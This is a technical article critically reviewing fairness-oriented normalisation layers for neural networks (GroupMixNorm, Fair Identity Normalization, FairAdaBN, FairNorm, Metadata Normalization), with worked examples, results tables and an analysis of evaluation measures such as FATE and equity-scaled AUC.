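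Keeping the gaps this small limits how many high earners a model can find without also flagging many low earners. Women are about a third of the people in Adult but only 15% of the high earners, so about 11% of women and 30% of men are high earners. If the true and false positive rates are the same for both sexes, the demographic parity gap is 0.19 times the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Keeping all three gaps below 0.03 limits that difference to about 0.3, even if the two rates differ between the sexes by as much as the limits allow. A model that wrongly flagged 5% of the low earners could therefore find only about a third of the high earners. Its average precision could still be high, because average precision depends on the ranking and not on the threshold for flagging someone.

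Pandey and colleagues report that on the Adult dataset, GroupMixNorm was fairer than the other methods on all three gaps, with little loss of average precision. Representation neutralisation was also fair but had lower average precision, and each version of Fair Mixup reduced only the gap it was trained on. On CelebA, GroupMixNorm was comparable to the best method on each measure and kept a high average precision.

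The comparison may have disadvantaged the other methods. GroupMixNorm has no trade-off setting, but the others need a penalty weight, and Pandey and colleagues took the range of weights from the original papers, which used different networks. For Adult, Chuang and Mroueh used two layers with a hidden size of 200, and Du and colleagues used three layers. On CelebA, Pandey and colleagues tried only two settings for one version of Fair Mixup and three for the other.

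Pandey and colleagues also measured fairness differently from Chuang and Mroueh, who trained Fair Mixup to equalise average predicted probabilities. Pandey and colleagues compared yes-or-no decisions, which are closer to what affects people but which Fair Mixup doesn't directly control. In an example from Chuang and Mroueh, 60% of one group get a score of 1 and the rest get 0, while everyone in the other group gets 0.6. The average scores are equal, but with a cut-off of 0.5, the positive rates are 60% and 100%. The hidden penalty derived above also acts on average scores, so it has the same weakness.

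### Do the features still encode the group?

Pandey and colleagues fitted two linear classifiers to the learned features, one to predict the sensitive attribute and one to predict the label. They computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights, which is 1 if the weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The similarity was 0.205 for the plain classifier and 0.06 with GroupMixNorm. With representation neutralisation, it ranged from 0.075 to 0.2, depending on the penalty weight.

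A low cosine similarity means that the features that predict sex are not the ones that predict the label. A classifier could still recover sex perfectly from a direction perpendicular to the one that predicts the label. With 50 features, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.14, so even the plain classifier's 0.205 is a modest overlap.

The comparison with representation neutralisation is doubtful because it may combine two different tests. Du and colleagues introduced the test, but their second classifier imitated the network's own decisions instead of predicting the true label. On Adult, the similarity fell from 0.272 to 0.075. Their method leaves the encoder frozen, so a classifier that predicts the true label from the encoder's features would get the same weights before and after neutralisation. The 0.075 in the later comparison matches their published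 figure and may simply come from their paper.

### New groups and trained models

In another experiment on Adult, Pandey and colleagues used race as the sensitive attribute. They trained only on white and Black people, then added people from all the other racial categories to the test data. GroupMixNorm again had smaller gaps and higher average precision than the other methods. It does nothing at inference, so the model can process people from new groups without any change. However, these new groups make up only about 5% of the dataset, and the published definitions of the gaps compare one group with everyone else. If white people were the reference group, the gaps would mostly reflect the treatment of Black people, who were in the training data. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model treated the new groups.

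The layer may also reduce bias in a model that is already trained. Pandey and colleagues trained a plain classifier on Adult, inserted GroupMixNorm and continued training on the validation set, which holds 20% of the data. They gave the other methods the same classifier and data. GroupMixNorm had the smallest gaps and the highest average precision, though the paper again shows these results only in a plot. If the results are reliable, the layer would be useful to an organisation that has a biased model and group labels for only a small share of its data.

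None of these experiments isolates the effect of the mixing. Pandey and colleagues do not report a version with λ fixed at one half, which would match the groups without the random shift, or a version with randomly assigned groups. Du and colleagues tested random groups with their own method, using data on medical spending. Their equalised odds measure, for which 0 is fair, was −0.210 for the plain network, −0.163 with random groups and −0.099 with group labels estimated from a biased model's confidence. Random groups gave about 40% of the improvement that the estimated labels gave. They explain that some random pairs still contain people from different groups. Random groups would be a cleaner test of GroupMixNorm, because large random groups have nearly equal means, so there would be almost no shift.

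### Later tests

No independent replication of GroupMixNorm seems to have appeared since 2023. However, in *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All*, Halevy, Hou and Badrinath (2024) retested Fair Mixup, one of the methods it outperformed. They used employment and income data from ten US states over four years, with up to 81 groups at a time. They combined accuracy with a measure of calibration within groups, which checks, for example, whether about 60% of the people in a group who were given a 60% chance of an outcome have that outcome.

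On this combined measure, both original versions of Fair Mixup did worse than plain training in nine of ten settings. The exception was predicting employment with disabled people as the only group, which is close to the situation Fair Mixup was designed for. Ordinary mixup, which blends random pairs of people and their labels without a fairness penalty, beat plain training in nine of the ten settings. Calibration differs from the three gaps, so these results do not directly contradict the earlier ones. But they make outperforming Fair Mixup less impressive and show how much a method's ranking can depend on the measure and the number of groups. Pandey and colleagues tested GroupMixNorm only with two groups in training and did not report calibration.

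## Giving each group its own scale and shift parameters

Group-wise standardisation keeps the groups aligned as long as everyone shares the scale and shift parameters, γ and β, that follow it. Some fairness layers instead learn a separate pair for each group:

y = γ(g) · (x − μ(g)) / σ(g) + β(g)

After this step, each group's values have mean β(g) and standard deviation |γ(g)|. Training can therefore produce any gap between the groups, including the one the layer just removed. Here are three possible settings in the running example.

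| Setting | γ and β for A | γ and β for B | Values in A | Values in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| Restored | 2.24 and 5 | 1.12 and 2.5 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Group label | 0 and 1 | 0 and −1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 |

The "restored" setting undoes the standardisation completely. The "group label" setting replaces the feature with group membership, which is possible because the layer receives each person's group as an input.

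When base rates differ, training favours the worst of these settings. In the earlier example of a large training set, 75% of group A and 25% of group B have positive labels, and the feature is useless within each group. The best straight-line score has an average squared error of 0.25 with the aligned values, 0.23 with the restored values and 0.19 with the group label. With the group label, everyone in A scores 0.75 and everyone in B scores 0.25, so a cut-off of 0.5 accepts all of A and none of B. With ordinary batch normalisation, the same cut-off would accept three quarters of A and one quarter of B. Separate parameters can therefore make a model less fair than ordinary batch normalisation would.

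In a network with many such layers, each standardisation removes the shift that the previous layer's parameters introduced, so the last layer before the classifier has the most direct influence. Earlier layers can still have an effect because the non-linear functions between layers turn a difference in shift into a difference in the shape of the distributions, which standardising does not remove.

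### Separate parameters without a penalty

A system for detecting glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause irreversible blindness, shows what can happen when nothing restrains these parameters. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Harvard Glaucoma Fairness*, assembled retinal scans from 3,300 patients, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white patients. They also proposed a layer called Fair Identity Normalization, which sits just before the network's final linear layer. For each feature z it computes

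ẑ = (z − μ(g)) / σ(g)

z′ = 0.7 ẑ + 0.3 z

Here μ(g) and σ(g) are learned weights with random starting values, and nothing ties them to the group's actual mean and standard deviation, so the layer only resembles group-wise standardisation. In effect, it only scales and shifts each group separately, with γ(g) = 0.7/σ(g) + 0.3 and β(g) = −0.7 μ(g)/σ(g). Together with the final linear layer, this gives each group its own version of the classifier.

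Luo and colleagues also tested a version in which all groups share the learned μ and σ, so we can see what separate parameters add. The figures below are percentages averaged over five training runs on maps of retinal thickness, with race as the sensitive attribute. The equalised odds gap is the larger of the differences in true and false positive rates.

| | No normalisation | Shared μ and σ | Separate μ and σ |
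|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all patients | 84.97 | 84.92 | 86.12 |
| AUC, Black patients | 79.46 | 81.22 | 82.15 |
| Demographic parity gap | 11.99 | 9.53 | 17.26 |
| Equalised odds gap | 13.93 | 11.04 | 15.22 |

Compared with no normalisation, the layer raised AUC by 2.69 points for Black patients, the group that the network served worst, and hardly changed it for Asian and white patients. Normalisation with shared parameters produced about two thirds of this gain. Separate parameters raised AUC a little further but widened both gaps, almost doubling the demographic parity gap.

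A wider demographic parity gap is not necessarily a fault. In this dataset, 61.4% of Black patients and 47.4% of Asian patients had glaucoma, so a perfect detector would have a gap of 14 points. Differences in base rates don't justify the equalised odds gap in the same way. When sex was the sensitive attribute, the base rates were closer (51.1% for women and 54.0% for men), and separate parameters slightly narrowed both gaps. This would be expected if the parameters pick up differences in base rates, but two attributes in one dataset are weak evidence.

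Luo and colleagues prefer a different measure, equity-scaled AUC. They object that the usual gaps can reward a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone. Their measure divides the overall AUC by 1 plus the sum of its distances from each group's AUC:

Equity-scaled AUC = AUC / (1 + Σ |AUC − AUC(g)|)

Equity-scaled AUC has a similar weakness, because it can rise when the model gets worse for one group. With ethnicity as the sensitive attribute, the layer raised equity-scaled AUC from 76.10 to 85.02, mostly because AUC for Hispanic patients fell from 95.83 to 84.72, closer to the average. That fall may be noise, since Hispanic patients made up only 2.6% of the dataset, which would be about 23 of the 900 people in the test set.

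In a follow-up, *Equitable artificial intelligence for glaucoma screening with fair identity normalization*, Shi, Luo and colleagues (2025) reported that the layer raised overall AUC from 0.82 to 0.85 and AUC for Black patients from 0.77 to 0.82. They again measured fairness with equity-scaled AUC. The accuracy gains for Black patients look fairly solid, but they come from fitting each group better rather than from removing group differences.

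### FairAdaBN and its penalty on predictions

Xu, Zhao and colleagues designed *FairAdaBN* for diagnosing skin disease from photographs. They wanted a compromise between one network that ignores the sensitive attribute and separate networks for each group, each of which would learn from only part of the data.

Their solution uses the same convolutions (the layers that extract visual patterns) for every group. Only the normalisation differs between groups, and it follows the formula at the start of this section. Like plain group-wise standardisation, this method requires the patient's group at test time.

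The separation is not complete. The main experiments used ResNet-152, a standard image network whose blocks each add their input to their output, so a group difference in the input can bypass the new layers. Xu and colleagues also kept the ordinary normalisation layer in what they call the residual branch of each block, because this made training converge faster.

To keep the separate parameters from working against fairness, they add a fairness penalty, the statistical disparity loss. For each diagnosis it takes the share of each group that receives this diagnosis, squares the difference between the shares and adds up the results:

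Penalty = Σ over diagnoses k of (share of group A diagnosed with k − share of group B diagnosed with k)²

If the network diagnosed 30% of one group and 20% of the other with eczema, for example, eczema would add 0.01 to the penalty. The training loss is the usual classification loss plus this penalty times a weight, which Xu and colleagues set to 1.

The published formula counts diagnoses with an indicator, which is 1 if the network predicts diagnosis k and 0 otherwise. This cannot work as printed, because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes which diagnosis ranks first. The derivative of the penalty is therefore zero nearly everywhere, and the penalty would have no effect on training. The code presumably uses predicted probabilities instead, which change smoothly, and the paper's text does mention prediction probability. Adding the penalty to an ordinary network also lowered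 accuracy by 2.5 points, far more than the variation between runs, which suggests that the penalty did affect training.

The penalty is a form of demographic parity, although Xu and colleagues evaluate their method by equal opportunity and equalised odds. The penalty acts on the predictions and does not directly limit γ(g) and β(g), so these parameters can differ between groups by any amount as long as the diagnoses are similar overall across groups.

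### Results on skin images

Xu and colleagues used two image datasets. Fitzpatrick-17k has 16,577 images in nine diagnostic categories, which they divided into light and dark skin at a ratio of about 7 to 3. ISIC 2019 has 25,331 images, also in nine categories, and sex was the sensitive attribute. The ordinary network performed better on dark skin than on light skin, and better on women than on men, so the groups they call unprivileged are light-skinned patients and men.

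They trained each model three times. The table gives the means over these runs in percentage points, along with the standard deviation for the gap. GroupDRO trains a network for whichever group has the highest loss, and EnD adds a loss term meant to separate the features from the sensitive attribute. FATE is a combined score explained below.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | Equalised odds gap | FATE |
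|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick-17k | Ordinary ResNet-152 | 87.53 | 10.54 ± 0.98 | |
| Fitzpatrick-17k | GroupDRO | 86.62 | 8.23 ± 1.25 | 20.91 |
| Fitzpatrick-17k | FairAdaBN | 84.72 | 7.73 ± 3.95 | 23.45 |
| ISIC 2019 | Ordinary ResNet-152 | 92.52 | 6.02 ± 1.66 | |
| ISIC 2019 | EnD | 92.13 | 5.10 ± 1.06 | 14.86 |
| ISIC 2019 | FairAdaBN | 89.11 | 4.76 ± 2.73 | 17.24 |

FairAdaBN had the smallest average gap on both datasets, but results varied too much between runs for us to be confident that it reduced the gap at all. The gap fell by 2.81 points on Fitzpatrick-17k, which is about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference. On ISIC 2019, the fall was 0.7 times the standard error. The loss of accuracy is much more certain, because it was more than ten standard errors on both datasets.

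On Fitzpatrick-17k, F1 fell from 78.41 to 73.31, almost twice the fall in accuracy. F1 combines precision (the share of positive diagnoses that are right) with recall (the share of true cases found). On ISIC 2019, FairAdaBN reached an F1 of 74.18, while an ordinary network trained on resampled data reached 83.12.

The meaning of the equalised odds figures is unclear. The paper defines the gap for two classes and gives a difference for each true label, but doesn't say how to combine them. For the separately trained networks on Fitzpatrick-17k, the equalised odds gap (9.72) is smaller than the equal opportunity gap (10.13), which would be impossible if the paper took the sum or the maximum of the absolute differences. A sum in which positive and negative differences cancel would allow this result. *FairREAD* has since used FairAdaBN as a baseline on medical images, with its own evaluation.

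### What the FATE score hides

Xu and colleagues proposed the Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off Efficiency, or FATE, because most fairness methods lose some accuracy and the usual gaps do not reflect this. It adds the relative change in accuracy to the relative reduction in a chosen gap:

FATE = (new accuracy − old accuracy) / old accuracy − λ · (new gap − old gap) / old gap

The user chooses the weight λ to reflect how much fairness matters. The paper sets it to 1, which gives −0.032 + 0.267 = 0.235 for FairAdaBN on Fitzpatrick-17k, or 23.45 in the paper's units.

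Accuracy and the gap both fell by exactly 2.81 points in this experiment. Even with λ set to 1, FATE counts a point of the gap 8.3 times as heavily as a point of accuracy, because the gap started at 10.54 and accuracy at 87.53. The smaller the original gap, the more heavily FATE weights each point of it. The paper's highest score, 48.79, uses the gap in false positive rates, which fell from about 1.00 to 0.48. That reduction of about half a percentage point outweighs the loss of 2.81 points in accuracy many times over.

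The rankings in the table depend on this choice. GroupDRO achieved 82% of FairAdaBN's reduction in the gap on Fitzpatrick-17k for about a third of the loss in accuracy. On ISIC 2019 EnD achieved 73% of the reduction for 11% of the loss. Many hospitals would prefer those trades, yet FATE puts FairAdaBN first both times. (EnD did worse on the false positive gap, which it widened.)

A model that gives every patient the same diagnosis is medically useless, but it has no gaps, so its FATE is its accuracy divided by the old accuracy. If that diagnosis were right for 40% of the images, the model would score 0.40 / 0.8753 = 0.457, or 45.7, almost double FairAdaBN's 23.45.

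Less extreme versions occur in practice. *FairNVT* (2026), which adds noise inside image classifiers to make them fairer, reports that smaller training batches lowered accuracy but improved the fairness measures. It attributes the improvement mainly to predictions moving closer to random guessing. Xu and colleagues advise using FATE only alongside separate measures of accuracy and fairness, and this advice matters a good deal for their own results.

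### The layer and the penalty apart

The most informative experiment for FairAdaBN tests its two parts separately. These are results on Fitzpatrick-17k, in percentage points:

| Version | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-152 | 87.5 | 10.4 |
| Layer only | 87.2 | 9.3 |
| Penalty only | 85.0 | 15.3 |
| Layer and penalty, weight 0.1 | 84.8 | 13.4 |
| Layer and penalty, weight 1 | 84.7 | 7.7 |
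| Layer and penalty, weight 2 | 84.6 | 8.5 |

The layer alone reduced accuracy only a little and narrowed the gap only slightly, which is consistent with separate parameters restoring part of the difference between groups. Surprisingly, the penalty alone made the gap much wider. Only the layer and penalty together narrowed it by a large amount. Xu and colleagues suggest that the two parts are connected because both treat the groups separately.

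A more specific explanation, which nobody seems to have tested, is that an ordinary network doesn't receive the patient's group, so it can reduce the penalty only by changing how it uses features that both groups share, and this may disturb correct diagnoses. FairAdaBN can instead shift one group's features until the rates of each diagnosis match across the groups, which is similar to choosing a separate cut-off for each group after training. If this is right, separate parameters are useful because they can move the groups relative to each other, and the penalty determines the direction.

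But the results are too erratic to strongly support any explanation. With the layer in place, a penalty weight of 0.1 gave a larger gap than no penalty, while a weight of 1 gave a smaller gap. Nearly all the loss of accuracy appeared at 0.1, and a penalty 20 times stronger added little. One would expect a penalty to act more gradually. Xu and colleagues chose the weight of 1 because it gave the best fairness in this comparison, and they report the same figures as their main result, so the choice could be due to a lucky set of runs.

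Performance fell more in tests with two other image networks. On VGG-19, the equalised odds gap fell from 11.78 to 10.48, but accuracy fell from 88.11 to 83.55 and the equal opportunity gap did not change noticeably. On DenseNet-121, the equalised odds gap fell from 11.47 to 8.30, but accuracy fell from 87.32 to 80.40, precision fell by almost 13 points, and the false positive gap grew. FATE for equalised odds was positive for both networks.

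### FairNorm and its penalties on features

The other design that combines separate parameters with a penalty is for graph neural networks. For each person, a layer of such a network takes a weighted average of the features of that person and their neighbours, multiplies it by learned weights, and applies a non-linear activation function.

Averaging over neighbours can preserve or even strengthen group differences if people mostly connect within their own group. One network Kose and Shen studied, Pokec-z, is a sample of a Slovak social network with users from two regions. Only 4% of its links join people from different regions, whereas 46% of random links would. The average over a user's neighbours therefore contains very little from the other region.

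Kose and Shen presented FairNorm in 2022 and published it the following year as *Fast&Fair* (2023). Its layer comes after the multiplication with learned weights and before the activation function:

y = γ(g) · (x − α(g) μ(g)) / σ(g) + β(g)

The new parameter α(g) is the share of the group's mean that the layer removes. When α(g) is 1, the layer standardises as usual, and when it is 0, the layer leaves the mean in. The idea comes from GraphNorm, an earlier normalisation layer that uses a single mean for the whole graph. In graph data, the mean can carry information about how people are connected, so removing all of it can limit what the network learns.

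After this layer, the mean of a group is

γ(g) · (1 − α(g)) · μ(g) / σ(g) + β(g)

A group difference can therefore return in three ways. Even with γ = 1 and β = 0 for every group, removing half of the mean in group A and all of it in group B would give group means of 1.12 and 0 in the running example.

Kose and Shen deal with this by adding two fairness penalties to the classification loss. The first is the squared distance between the two groups' mean features after the layer. It applies directly to the formula above, so it penalises every combination of parameters that reintroduces a difference in means. The second takes the largest distance of any member from the group's mean, for each feature and group, and adds up the squares of these distances. Unlike FairAdaBN's penalty, which requires a finished prediction, neither penalty needs labels or predictions, so in principle the method also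 works for unsupervised learning.

### The bound on the difference between groups

The second penalty is included because the activation function can separate the group means again after the first penalty has brought them together. Suppose a feature has the values −1 and 1 in group A and −2 and 2 in group B, so both means are 0. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative values with 0, which changes the means to 0.5 in group A and 1 in group B.

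Theorem 2 in the FairNorm paper limits how large this new gap can be. Write m(g) for a group's mean features before the activation function, M(g) for the means after it, and D(g) for the largest deviations from the mean before it. Then

‖M(A) − M(B)‖ ≤ L · (‖m(A) − m(B)‖ + ‖D(A)‖ + ‖D(B)‖)

L is the limit on how steeply the activation function can rise, and is at most 1 for common activation functions. After activation, each person's value therefore differs from the value at the group mean by at most L times that person's original deviation from that mean. Replacing every deviation with the largest one gives the bound.

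The bound is loose in general. In the small example it is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, while the actual gap is 0.5. A feature's largest deviation cannot be smaller than its standard deviation, which is |γ(g)| after the layer. So for any single feature the bound is at least |γ(A)| + |γ(B)|, even if the two groups are identical. It can come close to zero only if the scale parameters do, and later layers could then enlarge the features again. Kose and Shen claim only that lowering the bound can possibly reduce the actual difference. The theorem motivates the penalties but doesn't guarantee fair predictions.

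The second penalty was also extremely weak in the experiments, with a weight of at most 10⁻⁷. Even if the largest deviation were 10 for all 64 features in both groups, the penalty would add only about 0.001 to the loss for each normalisation layer. On Pokec-z, the demographic parity gap stayed between 1.35 and 1.48 points as the weight varied by a factor of 100.

### Why the layer speeds up training

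Theorem 1 compares how fast two simple linear graph networks train, one that subtracts each group's mean and one that subtracts nothing. In both, the distance between the current weights and the best weights shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. According to the theorem, this factor is, with high probability, better for the network that subtracts the mean.

For example, a large offset shared by many people makes the data much longer in one direction than in the others. Training then has to take small steps to remain stable in the long direction, which slows progress in the short ones. Subtracting the means shortens the long direction, so training can take larger steps.

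This mechanism is plausible, but the theorem covers only the subtraction, not the division by standard deviations, the learned parameters or the penalties. Its assumptions, as printed in the 2022 version, also contradict each other. The theorem assumes that the people's features have an expected value of zero, so their expected averages over neighbours are also zero. But it also assumes that the matrix of these expected averages has full rank, which a matrix of zeros cannot have. The argument would need features with non-zero means, or some other repair.

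Splitting by group does not seem to explain the faster training in the experiments. GraphNorm, which has no such split, sped up training about as much on two of the three datasets and slightly more on Pokec-z.

### Results on three graphs

Kose and Shen tested FairNorm on three graphs. Pokec-z and Pokec-n are samples of the same social network, with 7,659 and 6,185 users. The task in both is to predict a user's field of work, reduced to two classes, and the sensitive attribute is region. Recidivism has 18,876 defendants released on bail by US state courts between 1990 and 2009, linked if they have similar criminal records and demographics. The task is to predict whether a defendant would commit a violent crime, and the sensitive attribute is race.

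They trained a two-layer graph network on half the people and averaged the results over five random splits of the data. They compared two activation functions, ReLU and sigmoid (a smooth curve from 0 to 1). Each cell below gives the demographic parity gap followed by the equal opportunity gap, in percentage points.

| Activation and method | Pokec-z | Pokec-n | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ReLU** | | | |
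| No normalisation | 6.77 / 6.18 | 1.66 / 2.19 | 8.89 / 1.17 |
| Layer alone | 5.57 / 5.00 | 2.48 / 2.91 | 8.87 / 1.71 |
| Covariance penalty | 5.31 / 4.56 | 2.06 / 2.42 | 8.82 / 1.43 |
| Adversarial penalty | 2.41 / 2.16 | 2.09 / 2.21 | 8.58 / 1.26 |
| FairGNN (both of these) | 2.78 / 2.73 | 2.03 / 2.29 | 8.73 / 1.33 |
| Smoothed parity penalty | 2.12 / 3.38 | 1.85 / 2.03 | 8.74 / 1.05 |
| FairNorm | 1.35 / 1.90 | 1.26 / 1.22 | 8.45 / 0.90 |
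| **Sigmoid** | | | |
| No normalisation | 7.40 / 6.04 | 2.68 / 2.27 | 8.29 / 1.31 |
| Layer alone | 6.21 / 4.44 | 1.78 / 2.88 | 8.94 / 2.06 |
| Covariance penalty | 5.63 / 4.04 | 1.70 / 2.26 | 8.44 / 1.64 |
| Adversarial penalty | 3.08 / 3.00 | 1.56 / 2.25 | 8.72 / 1.59 |
| FairGNN (both of these) | 4.55 / 4.71 | 1.61 / 1.71 | 8.68 / 1.51 |
| Smoothed parity penalty | 1.85 / 2.27 | 1.64 / 2.53 | 8.20 / 1.04 |
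| FairNorm | 1.71 / 1.48 | 1.44 / 1.74 | 7.28 / 0.80 |

The rows for the layer alone are the most relevant to the problem of separate parameters. Compared with no normalisation, the layer reduced six of the twelve gaps and increased the other six. With ReLU, the demographic parity gap fell from 6.77 to 5.57 on Pokec-z but rose from 1.66 to 2.48 on Pokec-n. Most of these changes are no larger than the variation between data splits, so the layer by itself appears to have had no consistent effect on fairness.

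On Pokec-z, adding the penalties reduced the demographic parity gap from 5.57 to 1.35 with ReLU, a drop of more than five standard errors, while accuracy stayed at 70.7%. Nearly all of the reduction came from the penalty on the difference in means. With sigmoid, that penalty alone reduced the gap from 6.21 to 1.36, while the penalty on the largest deviations reduced it only to 5.67. Using both gave 1.71, slightly worse than the penalty on means alone.

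FairNorm had the smallest gap in eleven of the twelve comparisons, with accuracy close to that of the other methods throughout, but its lead over the best competitor was often small. On Pokec-z with ReLU, its demographic parity gap was 1.35, while the gaps for the competing penalties ranged from 2.12 to 5.31. The difference between 1.35 and 2.12 is well within the variation between splits. The table also compares penalties more than layers, because the competitors had a normalisation layer too, either the group-wise one or one for the whole graph, whichever was fairer.

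On Recidivism all the methods gave similar results, with demographic parity gaps between 8.45 and 8.89 for ReLU. The networks were right about 95% of the time and had small equal opportunity gaps, so the remaining parity gap probably reflects different base rates between the groups in the data. FairNorm did somewhat better with sigmoid, with a gap of 7.28 compared with 8.29 for no normalisation. The chosen weight for FairNorm's penalty on the means was only 0.01 on this dataset, compared with 10 to 1,000 on the two Pokec graphs.

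Neither Xu and colleagues nor Kose and Shen report the simplest alternative: standardising each group separately, subtracting its whole mean, and then using one γ and one β for all groups. This would make the group means equal at the layer without a penalty or a weight to tune. The separate parameters would be unnecessary if this version matched the full methods, but worse results would be evidence that some freedom to treat the groups differently is useful.

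## Regressing group membership out of the features

Metadata Normalization, which Lu and colleagues proposed in 2021, removes group means without any learned parameters that could restore them. It predicts each feature from group membership by linear regression and keeps only the unexplained part. Statisticians have long used this method, called residualisation, to clean data before analysing it. Lu and colleagues moved the regression into the network, where it runs on the features at every training step.

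The variables that the layer removes are called metadata. These are facts about a person or recording, such as sex, age or the hospital that made a scan, that are not part of the network's ordinary input.

### From least squares to group means

Let f be a column with one feature's values for N people. Let X be a table with a row for each person and a column for each metadata variable. The regression splits the feature into two parts:

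f = Xβ + r

Here Xβ is the part that the metadata explain and r is the residual. Least squares chooses the coefficients β that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so Xᵀ(f − Xβ) = 0, which gives

β = (XᵀX)⁻¹ Xᵀf

The layer then passes on only the residual:

r = f − Xβ = (I − X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ) f

Xᵀr = 0 means that no linear relationship with the metadata remains, if X includes a constant, either as a column of ones or as group columns that add up to one. A feature with no linear relationship to the metadata loses only its overall mean.

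To remove group membership, X needs one column per group, with a 1 for each member and a 0 for everyone else. In the running example, the diagonal of XᵀX contains the group sizes (4 and 4), and Xᵀf contains the sums of the groups' values (20 and 10). The coefficients are 20/4 = 5 and 10/4 = 2.5, which are the group means. The layer subtracts each group's mean from its members' values but does not change the spread within each group.

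| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| After residualisation | −3, −1, 1, 3 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 |
| Standard deviation after residualisation | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| After group-wise standardisation | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |

Group A is still twice as spread out as group B, and a later layer can use this to tell the groups apart. The rule "more than 2 away from zero means A" is right for six of the eight people, as was the rule "above zero means A" after batch normalisation. ReLU again turns the difference in spread into a difference in means, which are 1 for group A and 0.5 for group B.

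Another regression after the activation function would remove this new gap. Lu and colleagues therefore tested placing the layer at several depths of the same network, as well as only near the end. They suggest that a sequence of linear regressions may gradually remove non-linear effects too.

### Age, and several attributes at once

Regression does not equalise the groups' spreads, which is a disadvantage compared with group-wise standardisation, but it can handle continuous attributes such as age. Suppose that four people aged 20, 40, 60 and 80 have feature values of 1, 4, 5 and 8. With a column of ones and a column for age, the best-fitting line rises by 0.11 per year and predicts 1.2, 3.4, 5.6 and 7.8. The layer subtracts these predictions and passes on −0.2, 0.6, −0.6 and 0.2, which have no linear trend with age. Group-wise standardisation would have to divide age into bands, and age-related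 differences within each band would remain.

Regression also handles several attributes together. For two sexes and three racial categories, DAID's group-wise standardisation needs six means and six standard deviations per feature, while a regression needs four coefficients: a constant, one for sex and two for race. Age would add one more. Each coefficient is estimated from everyone in the data.

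This saving comes from assuming that the effects of the attributes add together. Take four equally large groups formed by two sexes and two racial categories. A feature averages 1 for women in the first category and men in the second, and 0 for the other two groups. Each sex then averages 0.5 overall, and so does each racial category. The regression therefore estimates no effect for either attribute, so the layer subtracts 0.5 from everyone and the differences between the four groups remain. Adding a column for each combination would fix this, but would again require estimating a separate mean for every group. Similarly, a straight line in age misses the pattern in a feature that is high in both the young and the old, but an extra column for age squared can capture much of it.

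### Estimating the coefficients from a batch

The formula for β uses the features of all N people, but each training step computes features only for the M people in the batch. Fitting a regression to each batch would require inverting a new matrix every time, and the coefficients would be unreliable in small batches.

Lu and colleagues found a compromise. The matrix XᵀX depends only on the metadata, which are known before training, so they compute its inverse once from the whole training set. Only the other factor, Xᵀf, has to come from the batch:

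β ≈ (N/M) · (XᵀX)⁻¹ · Σ xᵢfᵢ, summed over the batch

This shortcut introduces an error of its own. With one column per group, the formula becomes

β(g) ≈ (share of g in the batch / share of g in the training set) × mean of g in the batch

The layer therefore subtracts each group's batch mean only if the batch has the same group proportions as the training set. Suppose the two groups are equally common in training, but a batch of eight has five people from A and three from B, with the usual means of 5 and 2.5. The layer subtracts 1.25 × 5 = 6.25 from everyone in A and 0.75 × 2.5 = 1.875 from everyone in B. This moves A's mean from 2.5 above B's to 1.875 below it. Drawing every batch in the training proportions would prevent this particular error.

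For use after training, the layer keeps a moving average of the coefficients:

β(average) ← η · β(batch) + (1 − η) · β(average)

The constant η controls how much each new batch contributes to the averaged coefficients β. The deployed model subtracts Xβ using these averages, which play the same role as running statistics in batch normalisation. The model still needs each person's metadata to compute Xβ.

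### Putting the label in the regression

When base rates differ, a feature that is useful for the task will differ between the groups for that reason alone, and subtracting the group means would remove some of its useful signal. Lu and colleagues therefore offer a version with the true label y in the regression:

f = Xβ(X) + yβ(y) + r

The layer estimates all the coefficients together but subtracts only the part that belongs to the metadata:

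output = f − Xβ(X)

Suppose a feature is 4 points higher for people with a positive label, and 2 points higher for people in group A than for people in group B with the same label. The regression estimates both differences, and the layer removes the 2-point group difference and keeps the 4-point label difference. This is a simple form of class-conditional alignment, which matches group statistics only among examples with the same true label. The layer needs labels only during training, because the deployed model never subtracts the label's part.

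### Squared distance correlation

Ordinary correlation would be a poor test of this layer, since the regression is designed to remove exactly that. A later layer might still use a non-linear relationship. Lu and colleagues therefore measure success with squared distance correlation, a statistic from *Measuring and testing dependence by correlation of distances* (2008). The calculation has four steps:

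1. For every pair of people i and j, compute the distance aᵢⱼ between their features and the distance bᵢⱼ between their metadata.
2. From each entry in the table of a's, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the mean of the whole table. Call the results Aᵢⱼ, and do the same with the b's to get Bᵢⱼ.
3. Average the products AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ over all pairs.
4. Divide by √(average of A² × average of B²).

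The result lies between 0 and 1, and it is high when people with very different metadata have very different features. In a whole population, it is 0 only if the metadata and features are independent. For example, if a variable is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its ordinary correlation with its own square is 0, but the squared distance correlation is 0.32. The formula uses only distances, so the features can be a list of hundreds of numbers while the metadata are a single number.

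### A task with a known ceiling

For most real datasets, nobody knows how accurate a network would be if it ignored the unwanted variable. Lu and colleagues built an artificial task where that accuracy can be calculated. It has 2,000 small images in two classes of 1,000. Each image contains several blurred spots. The network should tell the classes apart by the strength of the spots on one diagonal, while the strength of another spot is the unwanted metadata variable. Both strengths are random numbers between 1 and 4 in the first class and between 3 and 6 in the second.

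A network that uses only the legitimate clue has to guess when that clue lies between 3 and 4, which happens for a third of the images. It gets half of these wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 − 1/6 = 83.3%. A network that uses both clues has to guess only when both lie between 3 and 4. This happens for a ninth of the images, which raises the limit to 94.4%. Accuracy well above 83.3% therefore shows that the network uses the metadata variable.

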